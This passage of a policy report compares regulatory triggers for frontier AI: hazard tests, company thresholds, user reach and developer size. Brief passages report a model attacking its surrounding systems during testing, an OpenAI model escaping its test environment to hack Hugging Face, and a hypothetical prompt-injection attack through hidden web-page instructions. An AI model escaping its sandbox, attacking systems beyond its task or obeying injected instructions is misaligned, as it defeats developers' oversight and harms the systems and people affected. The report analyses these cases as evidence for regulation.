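Finally, the law has to specify what happens when a model reaches the threshold. The developer might have to notify a regulator, guard the model more closely, restrict who can use it or delay its release.

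### Vanschoren's two-part trigger

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes combining hazard tests with a general capability score to classify models under the EU AI Act. He wrote this study for the Joint Research Centre and also co-wrote Hobbhahn's proposal for the score. His hazards come from the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how providers can meet their duties under the Act:

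- cyber attacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of control over autonomous models

Because hazard tests are expensive, Vanschoren proposes testing in two tiers. The first gives every general-purpose model a cheap set of capability benchmarks and some quick tests for manipulation and loss of control, perhaps with simulated users. A model that scores below a minimum and shows no warning signs normally needs no further tests.

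Models that score above the minimum move to the second tier, where testers examine specific hazards in more depth. Models intended for high-risk fields such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure also move to the second tier, whatever their general score. Vanschoren would have a group of experts from several disciplines set the minimum score.

This would save a lot of money. If a regulator used Hobbhahn and colleagues' MMLU-Pro cut-off for the first tier, it would need detailed hazard tests for at most 14 of their 33 models, plus any others that raised red flags or were meant for high-risk fields.

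But the saving partly undermines the main purpose of Vanschoren's proposal, which is to find models that are unremarkable in general but dangerous in one field. His first tier doesn't test every model for cyber or weapons-related abilities, so a small model with exceptional hacking skills could score below the minimum and receive no further testing. Adding a few automated cyber and biology tests to the first tier would reduce this risk. Anthropic already takes a similar approach with Haiku 5.5. Because the model is not at the frontier, Anthropic used only automated tests to assess it for CB-1.

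Vanschoren is also not entirely clear about how the two results combine. He recommends classifying models on "a combination" of high general capability and demonstrated harmful tendencies. If a model had to meet both conditions, a very capable model that did well on the safety benchmarks would fall outside the class, although Article 51 already includes it on capability alone. If either condition were enough, the safety benchmarks would add models whose general scores are too low to qualify. His argument that safety benchmarks should catch models "regardless of" their general intelligence fits the second reading better.

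Under the second reading, the European Commission would probably have to use its power to designate models individually, because a hazard test can't show that a model matches the most advanced ones overall. The criteria for designation in Annex XIII include benchmarks and evaluations. If a model was dangerous in only one field, the Commission would have to argue that its impact was equivalent to that of the most advanced models. The Act's definition of systemic risk gives this argument some support, since it covers foreseeable harm to public health, safety and security. However, designation would be slower than the presumption based on compute because it requires a separate decision for each model.

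### What present benchmarks miss

Vanschoren considers tests for cyber attack fairly mature, and describes several efforts to test for weapons-related abilities. He thinks tests for manipulation and loss of control are still at an early stage. A survey he cites lists 144 safety evaluations, but that number gives a misleading impression of coverage. Many of them cover only very specific issues, and many contain questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Much of the older research is also about offensive or biased content, whereas the Code of Practice puts more emphasis on misuse and security.

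Some available tests are weak proxies for the hazards. One manipulation benchmark measures whether a model can persuade another AI model to transfer money, which may be a poor predictor of how well it persuades people. For loss of control, Vanschoren cites METR's time horizon, which is closer to a general capability score than to a test of whether a model would evade human control.

What a model can do also differs from what it tends to do. AI Luminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 hazards and measures how well a model resists requests for dangerous or illegal help. Many models fail more than 10% of the time. But a model that refuses every such request would pass even if it could answer them all. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, other people can train it to stop refusing. A trigger for misuse should therefore test ability with the safeguards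 off, in line with the European Commission's refusal to exempt models because of their safeguards.

Tendencies matter more for loss of control, where the danger comes from the model's own actions. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test that gave models very hard or impossible security tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. Astra is much better at hacking, so a trigger based on ability would rank it as the greater risk, while one based on tendencies would rank Sol higher.

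Testing tendencies also means examining more than the final result. The researcher Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that a test of an agent booking a flight might check only whether the booking was correct and miss a serious mistake along the way. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

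Besides fixed benchmarks, Vanschoren wants experts to probe models by hand and monitoring to continue after release, because benchmarks can't anticipate every harmful use and skilled attackers may find ways around them.

### Executive Order 14409

The United States adopted a trigger based on one hazardous capability in June 2026, through President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Unlike President Biden's revoked order, it contains no compute threshold. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities and to determine when a model should count as a "covered frontier model".

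The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, makes that decision. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and, as appropriate, others from the Department of War.

The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. Their early access is meant to help secure critical infrastructure, so the designation is partly a way to get models to defenders early. The order separately told CISA to make it easier for organisations such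 as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to use covered models, where appropriate.

Section 3 does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. It also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that is exceptionally helpful for biological weapons could fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a continuing shift from AI safety under the Biden order to security.

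The 60 days ended on 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration had met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. A White House official told CBS News that the administration would discuss the framework with industry on 4 August (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported on 13 October that the administration still had not released the framework, so even which models it covered was unclear. The order doesn't require the government to publish the threshold or the names of designated models.

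Some observers doubt that the arrangement is voluntary. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), by Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal policy institute, argues that the result amounts to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) likewise calls it a "de facto involuntary" approval regime.

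These cases are good evidence that the government can influence a launch without a formal licence. They are much weaker evidence about the new trigger, because the government took both steps before the benchmarks were due. The public lost access to Anthropic's models through export controls, which rest on a separate legal power.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation to catch errors. It proposes letting federally funded research centres act as assessors, since they already have secure facilities and staff with security clearances, and don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. This would take extra time, but someone outside the NSA could check the benchmarks without making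 them public.

### Thresholds that companies have reached

For several years, AI companies have had policies that commit them to stronger protections when a model reaches a hazard threshold. Two recent examples are OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, which it assigned to GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, which it applies to Claude Opus 5.5. The table compares them with the threshold in the US order.

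| | OpenAI's Critical cyber level | Anthropic's CB-1 | US covered frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets from a general goal | Significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons | Advanced cyber tasks, up to a classified level |
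| Evidence | Public and private benchmarks, tests led by experts | Automated tests, and for frontier models also tests with experts and other participants | Classified benchmarks |
| Who decides | OpenAI | Anthropic | Director of the NSA |
| What follows | Stronger safeguards during development and before release | Safeguards that include filters to block such help | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days |

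OpenAI restricted work on Astra before it was sure that the model had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced on 7 August that it could not rule this out. It then paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the level. If a law had required the stricter controls only after this conclusion, they would have come 25 days later.

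The tests also show why a benchmark score needs supporting evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark for exploiting known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training. It built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, on which Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. With only 20 flaws, the score of a model that solved half of them would have a 95% margin of error of about 22 percentage points. The more convincing evidence came from experts, who watched Astra find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and develop working attacks. OpenAI published results from a version with the access it gives approved security defenders, so they reflect more capability than ordinary customers can access.

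OpenAI announced the launch of Astra in *Safety overview* (2026) two days after the model was designated Critical, having judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough. At first, it limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. In a test of attempts to get around the restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters and monitoring would have to stop the remaining 8.5%. A legal trigger that followed the same pattern would need someone to judge the safeguards as well as the capability.

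Anthropic's CB-1 is a lower threshold in a different field, so the two designations don't show which model is more dangerous. Anthropic had already treated Opus 5 as a CB-1 model in July, before it released Opus 5.5. It now also applies the label to the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 and to Haiku 5.5, its fastest small model. The label alone doesn't determine a model's safeguards. Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards than Opus 5, including limits on some biology research, although Anthropic says neither model reaches CB-2.

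Anthropic has also changed the wording of CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new one applies if a model could replace world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon from start to finish. Anthropic called this a clarification when it released Opus 4.8 in May 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach because other kinds of help no longer count.

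In its later system card, *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. It said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for previous models. Under the earlier wording, the same evidence might well have put Mythos 5 over the threshold.

In all these cases, the company that wanted to sell the model also wrote the threshold, ran or commissioned the tests and decided what the results meant. That is a clear conflict of interest, but it hasn't made the thresholds meaningless, since both companies have announced results that delayed them or limited what they could sell. A law could build on their methods, but it would need to set the wording of the threshold and let someone outside the company review the decision.

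### Where hazard tests help a regulator

The best argument for a hazard test is that it measures something close to the harm. Like a capability score, it works regardless of how a developer made the model. A good hazard test could find a dangerous skill that a student model learned from its teacher, and would work just as well on a merged model or one that volunteers trained over the internet. The case of Haiku 5.5 suggests that this matters in practice, since a trigger aimed only at the largest or most capable models could miss a small one that meets CB-1.

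But a regulator can't run uplift studies on every new release, so it would still need a cheaper way to pick out that small model. Training compute, a general capability score and a short set of automated hazard tests would each miss different models, so a regulator that used several of them would miss fewer.

Like capability scores, tests for dangerous capabilities come late. OpenAI tightened the controls on Astra after tests had revealed its abilities, when the model was already worth stealing. The US framework lets developers submit unfinished models for testing, but passing an early test doesn't rule out dangerous capabilities in the finished model, because later training may add them.

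Governments as well as companies have to pay for testing. The US Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A centre in that condition would struggle to repeat a company's most demanding tests.

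Some tests are hard for outsiders to repeat even with enough money. MCNAIR used public evidence to review Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* points out that the decision depends on tests that need a lot of human work. Publishing the tests in full would make them easier to check, but some weapons-related questions might help attackers. A regulator would probably have to keep parts of the tests secret and give cleared assessors access to them.

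Outside auditors may soon have a larger role in the United States. Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a separate White House accord in September 2026. It covers controls on cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety. The accord is voluntary, and the companies will choose their own auditors. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit what independent evaluators see and can stop using them. If a company's legal duties are to depend on a hazard test, the assessor needs a right of access that the company can't withdraw.

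## Number of users and size of the developer as triggers

Training compute, capability scores and hazard tests describe the model, but the harm a model causes also depends on how many people use it and how well its developer manages the risks. A regulator could therefore base a trigger on the number of users or the size of the developer.

### Why wide use can be a risk in itself

A model with ordinary abilities can cause harm if enough people rely on it. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) point out that chat assistants influence what information people see and how it is framed. A slight bias that hardly matters in one answer could shift public opinion if it is repeated in answers to millions of people. Any reasonably capable language model could have such a bias. The study's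 examples include a model that tends to argue against AI regulation when asked about it, and one that reinforces gender stereotypes in the stories it writes.

These risks differ from those of frontier models. Röttger and colleagues don't think wide use alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but they believe its harms are almost certainly happening already. The harms also come from ordinary use, so measures against criminals would do little to prevent them. The study explains how assistants could change people's opinions but doesn't measure how much any assistant has done so.

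Wide use also makes a model a common point of failure. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a hypothetical system with hundreds of millions of users, including people, companies and government agencies. An attacker who hid instructions in web pages that the system reads could make it fail in many places at once, even if the system had no dangerous abilities of its own.

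The EU's duties for models with systemic risk fit these problems only partly. In the third draft of the Code of Practice, which Röttger and colleagues examined, all four main risks came from frontier capabilities, and discrimination and threats to democratic processes were on a secondary list. A provider could include tests for bias in its risk reports, but other duties, such as protecting the model against theft, don't address political bias.

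### The user criteria in EU law

Two of the seven criteria that the Commission has to consider for designation under the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* (2024) concern users. One is whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach, which the Commission presumes once the model has been made available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The other is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex gives no threshold.

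Passing 10,000 business users doesn't automatically put a model in the systemic-risk class, because the presumption covers only one criterion and the Commission still has to decide whether to designate the model. The number of business users is also a poor guide to how many people use a model. A bank with 50,000 employees could count as one business user, while 10,000 self-employed translators would meet the threshold. "Made available" is ambiguous too. A cloud company that offers 100 models to 10,000 business customers has arguably made all 100 available to them, even if most customers use only two or three.

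It is unclear whether reach alone could justify designating a model as posing systemic risk. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act allows thresholds to take account of the number of users a model may affect, and treats significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. But Article 3 defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so the provider of a widely used model without them would have a reasonable argument against designation on reach alone. Röttger and colleagues consider it legally feasible to use reach as one criterion among several.

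### How to count users

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model, for example by typing a question or uploading a document. Someone who reads an article that a model wrote doesn't count. If such readers did count, the major models would reach almost everyone on the internet, and the measure would no longer distinguish between them.

Anyone who offers access to models through an app, a website, or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to a model, would report each model's number of EU users every month. A user would count only after sending more than N requests that month. Röttger and colleagues want N to be above 1, to exclude people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users.

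| Type of access | What the provider counts | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| App or website with registration | Registered users above N requests | People with several accounts |
| App or website without registration | Internet (IP) addresses above N requests | One person can use several addresses |
| API | API users above N requests | One API user may run an app with many users |

The API count could cause the largest error. To correct it, Röttger and colleagues would also require reports from companies that build apps on someone else's model. Suppose a developer's own app has 3 million registered EU users, another 400,000 addresses use it without registration, and the API has 20,000 users. Two of these API users are companies whose own apps have 900,000 and 60,000 users. The total is

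3,000,000 + 400,000 + 20,000 + 900,000 + 60,000 = 4,380,000.

Without the reports from the two companies, the total would be 22% lower, at 3.42 million. The total will count some people twice because they use the same model in two apps. Röttger and colleagues expect this effect to be negligible, though it could grow if many people use the same model at work and at home.

A regulator could not get these figures from a survey, because most people don't know which version of a model they are using. Downloads, search volume and news coverage are easy to track, but they measure popularity rather than how many people in the EU used a model in a given month.

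The proposal has two thresholds. The reporting threshold applies to a provider's total users across all its general-purpose models. Röttger and colleagues expect it to be in the thousands, which would require hundreds of providers to report. They prefer counting users to measuring revenue or staff, because a small company can serve many people. The trigger threshold applies to one model's users across all providers and would probably be in the millions.

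Too little data is public to set either threshold well. Röttger and colleagues therefore suggest that reporting begin several months before the regulator sets the final thresholds. The regulator could then choose a reporting threshold that covers, for example, 90% of users or the 100 largest providers. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand these reports.

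### What a user count misses

Röttger and colleagues would not count people who download an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can copy, and run it only for themselves. These people would add little to a total in the millions, and asking individuals to report would be impractical. Excluding them is reasonable if the concern is a gradual effect on public opinion, but one private copy may be enough for a cyberattack.

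Companies that host open models for others would have to report only if their number of users exceeded the threshold. If 2,000 small hosts each served 900 people, a threshold of 1,000 users would leave out 1.8 million people. Röttger and colleagues expect a few large providers to serve most users, which would limit this problem.

Automated agents are harder to fit into a count of people. Suppose one customer runs 1,000 agents that each send one request a minute. In a 30-day month they send

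1,000 × 60 × 24 × 30 = 43.2 million requests,

as many as a million people who each ask about 43 questions. The API count would still record one user. A regulator concerned about agents would need to count requests or running agents as well.

A model also has no customers before release, although staff may already use it and testers may connect it to other systems. In July 2026, one of the most advanced American AI systems broke out of its developer's testing environment, as Representative Erin Houchin said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The system was an OpenAI model that hacked the AI company Hugging Face, an incident Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *AI #179 Part 2*. Counting customers would have given no warning of it.

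### The case for regulating the developer

A trigger based on the developer can apply before a model has any users, so it can cover testing and internal use. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that such entity-based triggers should be the main approach for frontier AI. They compare AI developers to banks. A medicine usually stays as safe as it was when it left the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe financial product dangerous. US law therefore regulates many financial institutions partly by size.

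In their view, many of the risks come from a developer's activities, regardless of any one model's properties. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method, an employee might sabotage the company's security systems, or managers might quietly abolish an internal safety body. Models can also be more dangerous together. A developer might have a highly capable agent that knows nothing about making biological weapons, and a weaker model that does. Assessing each model separately, as a rule might require, could miss what they can do together.

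Training methods also change faster than the companies that use them. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the governor vetoed it in September. Shortly before the veto, OpenAI released o1 and the much smaller o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models in programming and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini would almost certainly have been below the bill's threshold. A trigger based on a developer's spending would have covered OpenAI whichever training method it used.

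Entity-based rules also make it less important to decide when an altered model becomes a new one. A developer could report regularly on any major capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its models, and report major decisions as they happened. A trigger based on the developer's size gives it no reason to avoid testing for dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers might test less if discovering such an ability brought them under the law.

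Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Using total spending avoids having to divide costs between models, but someone still has to decide what counts as AI research. A draft federal statute by Ball counts spending "predominantly attributable" to frontier AI research and leaves out general overhead. A company that used a data centre 45% for research and 55% for customers might argue that none of the data centre's cost counted.

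### Revenue and spending in US laws

American lawmakers have adopted size conditions but combine them with training compute. The table includes Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample for comparison. In the laws and the bill, a developer's revenue and spending include those of its affiliates, which are companies under common control with it.

| Law or proposal | Compute condition | Size condition | Period |
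|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, large developer | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | Previous calendar year |
| Illinois SB 315, large developer | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | Previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Previous 36 months |
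| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Previous 36 months |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | None | AI research spending above $1 billion | Previous calendar year, or planned for the current one |

The California figures come from Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. American Legal Blogger says the conditions in the New York, California and Illinois laws are similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard.

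In all these laws, and in the FRONTIER Act, size determines only which of the developers that meet the compute condition get heavier duties. Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires every developer of a frontier model to publish a basic report when it releases the model and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours. From 2028, large developers must also publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year.

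The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create similar duties nationwide and override closely related state rules. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo annual audits. Very large developers would also need a licensed verification organisation to continuously assess whether their precautions were adequate, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The bill was still in committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

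The federal bill and the state laws would sometimes differ on which developers count as large. A start-up that spent $2 billion on AI over three years and earned $90 million would be large under the bill, but not in California or Illinois. An older company with annual revenue of $800 million and AI spending of $400 million over three years would be large in both states, but not under the bill. A laboratory that spent $5 billion before selling anything would fall outside the upper tiers of all three, although Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample would cover it.

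The procedures for changing the thresholds also differ. California's Department of Technology recommends each year whether to update the definitions, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The FRONTIER Act requires a review at least every two years but allows officials only to raise the thresholds. Officials must also consider improvements in algorithms, but these are a reason to lower the compute threshold, which only Congress could do.

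Both SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act cover some use before release. In Illinois, a large developer's framework must address internal use, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight. Every three months, the developer must normally send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such limit, so a developer would probably have to report it if a frontier model escaped a test without hurting anyone.

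### Three developers

Three invented developers show how the triggers differ. The reach trigger here is 1 million EU users, a number chosen for illustration.

| | Large laboratory | Small, efficient firm | Volunteer collective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of main model | 3 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^23 |
| EU users | 30 million | 3 million | 20,000 |
| EU business users | 50,000 | 4,000 | None registered |
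| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $40 million | None |
| AI spending over three years | $20 billion | $90 million | Almost none |
| Reach trigger | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Annex XIII presumption of high impact | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| SB 53 and SB 315 | Large developer | Not covered | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Very large developer | Not covered | Not covered |

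The laboratory's main model meets every condition, so the choice of trigger matters most for its other models. If the laboratory distils a smaller model using 5 × 10^24 FLOP, that model isn't a frontier model under Illinois law. The reporting duties therefore don't apply to it, though the law encourages developers to report incidents involving such models. An entity-based law of the kind Ball and Ramakrishnan want could cover the laboratory's work on both models.

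Only the reach trigger covers the small firm. That is useful if the concern is bias, but if the model is exceptionally good at hacking, the trigger covers it only because the firm happened to release it widely. The firm could have kept it private or sold it to ten customers. Even with revenue of $600 million a year, the firm would remain outside the state laws until it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

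The collective falls outside every trigger at its present size. If it later passed 10^26 operations, Illinois could treat it as a developer, because the law's definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert". The collective would then have to publish the basic report and report incidents, but without revenue it would never need a safety framework or an audit. The FRONTIER Act covers any "entity" but doesn't define the word, so it is less clear whether the act applies to a loose group. A spending condition would also leave out most of the resources used in the run if volunteers paid for their own chips and electricity.

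### Objections to size triggers

A company could try to stay below a spending threshold by dividing its research among several firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat firms under common control as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. Laws still need to define control carefully. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and the Illinois law count companies under direct or indirect control. The FRONTIER Act's definition mentions only control through an intermediary, so read literally, it might leave out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly.

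Conditions based on past revenue can also take effect too late. Mowshowitz makes this objection to the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, which would require some companies to be able to shut down their models. Because the bill uses a model's past revenue, it would not cover a new model on its first day, which he considers the most dangerous. Using the whole company's revenue would help with established developers but not with new ones. If a start-up's revenue rose from $100 million in 2027 to $3 billion in 2028, it would not count as a large developer in Illinois until January 2029. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample reduces the delay by including planned spending.

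Another objection is that a size condition may be unnecessary. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* points out that the cost of training already keeps small developers below a high compute threshold. But once falling prices let smaller companies reach 10^26 operations, a size condition would keep the heaviest duties on the largest developers.

The Center for Data Innovation prefers a federal definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks, and wants the government to update that definition as models improve. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that experts still disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and how to measure them, and that regulation should help settle those questions. They accept that a law might also cover any developer whose model clearly showed highly dangerous capabilities, but they would introduce such a trigger cautiously.

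The most serious weakness of size triggers is that they miss smaller firms with dangerous models. If models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, regulating only the largest companies would leave much of the danger in place. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they don't have a very good answer. Separate rules might work while only a few smaller firms had such models, but probably not for long. Strict controls on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models, and keep regulating the companies that build those models.

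## How an expert panel can devise a metric

Triggers based on company size miss small firms with dangerous models, hazard tests come late, and training compute is a poor guide to a model's individual skills. A regulator has to decide which of these faults to accept, but companies keep much of the relevant evidence secret. Governments often give such problems to an expert panel. The panel has to decide what the trigger should identify, list the possible measures, score them, choose a way to combine the best ones, and draft a definition that a court could apply.

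### What the trigger should pick out

Existing laws give a panel some direction. Under Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. In California, the term "frontier model" is meant to cover models at the frontier of AI development, and "large frontier developer" is meant to cover well-resourced developers of such models.

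Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because tracking a fixed level of capability gets harder as algorithms improve. A threshold for that purpose has to rise as training runs grow. One meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous skill has to fall as training gets more efficient, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes for long.

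Erben and colleagues also say that science alone can't easily settle which models a threshold should capture. Lawmakers or the regulator should therefore make that choice and leave the panel to find a metric that identifies those models.

Suppose a regulator wants to identify general models that can break into an ordinary company's network without human help, for $1,000 or less. Developers of these models will need to get an outside evaluation before release. The panel should know about this requirement from the start, because a false alarm that delays a release by months is much worse than one that only makes the company fill out a form.

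### Scoring the candidates

The panel can judge each possible measure by how well it predicts the harm, how early the developer knows its value, how easily an outsider can check it, how hard it is to game, how much it costs, and whether it will still work if training methods change. The table gives illustrative scores for five candidates in the network example, from 1 (poor) to 3 (good).

| Candidate | Predicts harm | Known early | Easy to check | Hard to game | Cheap | Survives new methods | Total |
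|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| General capability score | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Cyber hazard test | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Number of users | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Developer's research spending | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 14 |

Research spending gets the highest total and the cyber test gets the lowest. Yet the cyber test directly measures whether a particular model can break into a network, while research spending reveals almost nothing about that. With a weight of w on prediction, the cyber test scores 7 + 3w and research spending scores 13 + w, so the test scores higher only when w is more than 3.

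The totals are therefore a bad way to choose a single metric. The separate scores are more useful because they show which measures make up for each other's faults. For example, research spending and training compute are available before training, and the cyber test identifies the dangerous models later.

Experts surveyed for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) generally agreed that thresholds should be justified, future-proof, verifiable by outsiders and enforceable by authorities, and should account for uncertainty. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* (part of SB 53) favours definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before they train or deploy a model. The California criteria don't include how well a definition predicts harm, though the purpose of the law implies it. A reviewer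 who followed only those criteria could choose a simple measure over one that predicts harm better.

Choosing the tests behind a measure also takes judgement. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a benchmark should be generally accepted, and mention more than 100 citations as one possible sign of acceptance. They admit that such indicators are arbitrary and open to cherry-picking, so they give the final say to the body that selects the benchmarks. A citation rule would also exclude most tests for newly discovered hazards, because researchers would not have had time to cite them.

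### Estimates with the Delphi method and the IDEA protocol

Some of the scores depend on facts that nobody has measured. The panel may need to know, for example, how many models below a compute threshold will soon be able to break into a network. If the members discuss this as a group, the most senior or confident person can sway the others before they have said what they think.

Structured elicitation is a way of collecting expert judgements that reduces this problem. The best-known version is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Each expert privately gives an estimate and the reasons for it. A facilitator shares these anonymously with the group, and each expert then privately makes a second estimate. The facilitator may repeat this process before combining the final estimates, often by taking the median.

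The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate) adds an open discussion between two private rounds of estimates. The discussion is for sharing evidence and clearing up misunderstandings, and the experts don't have to agree at the end. Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate, and states how confident they are that the true value lies within the range. The facilitator usually averages the second-round answers.

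In the network example, the regulator asks seven experts how many of the next 100 general models trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP will be able to break into its test network for $1,000 or less. This question will eventually have a definite answer.

| Expert | First estimate | Main reason | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Assumed one short attempt per model | 10 |
| B | 5 | Small models lose track of long attacks | 8 |
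| C | 8 | Few developers of this size train models for security work | 12 |
| D | 10 | Extrapolated from last year's models | 15 |
| E | 20 | Distilled models inherit skills from their teachers | 20 |
| F | 40 | Assumed a budget of $10,000 | 25 |
| G | 60 | Reinforcement learning will spread quickly | 45 |

The median rises from 10 to 15, and the range between the second-lowest and second-highest estimates narrows from 5–40 to 10–25. Much of the early disagreement came from A and F, who had misread the question. G understood it and still expects far more dangerous models than anyone else.

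These numbers could change the regulator's decision. Suppose the regulator had said it would rely only on a compute threshold of 10^25 if at most 10 of the 100 smaller models could break in. The median from the first round would have met that condition, but the median from the second would not. The mean would have failed it in both rounds, at about 21 and then 19, because a few high estimates pull it up. The panel should therefore decide how to combine the answers before anyone sees them.

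The ranges need some arithmetic, because experts choose different levels of confidence. Suppose D's second estimate is 15, with a range of 5 to 30 and 70% confidence. To compare it with the others at 90%, the facilitator can widen each side by a factor of 90/70:

15 − (15 − 5) × 90/70 ≈ 2

15 + (30 − 15) × 90/70 ≈ 34

D's adjusted range is therefore 2 to 34. The adjustment is only a convention, and it assumes that D's stated confidence roughly matches how often D's ranges contain the true value, which the facilitator can check later.

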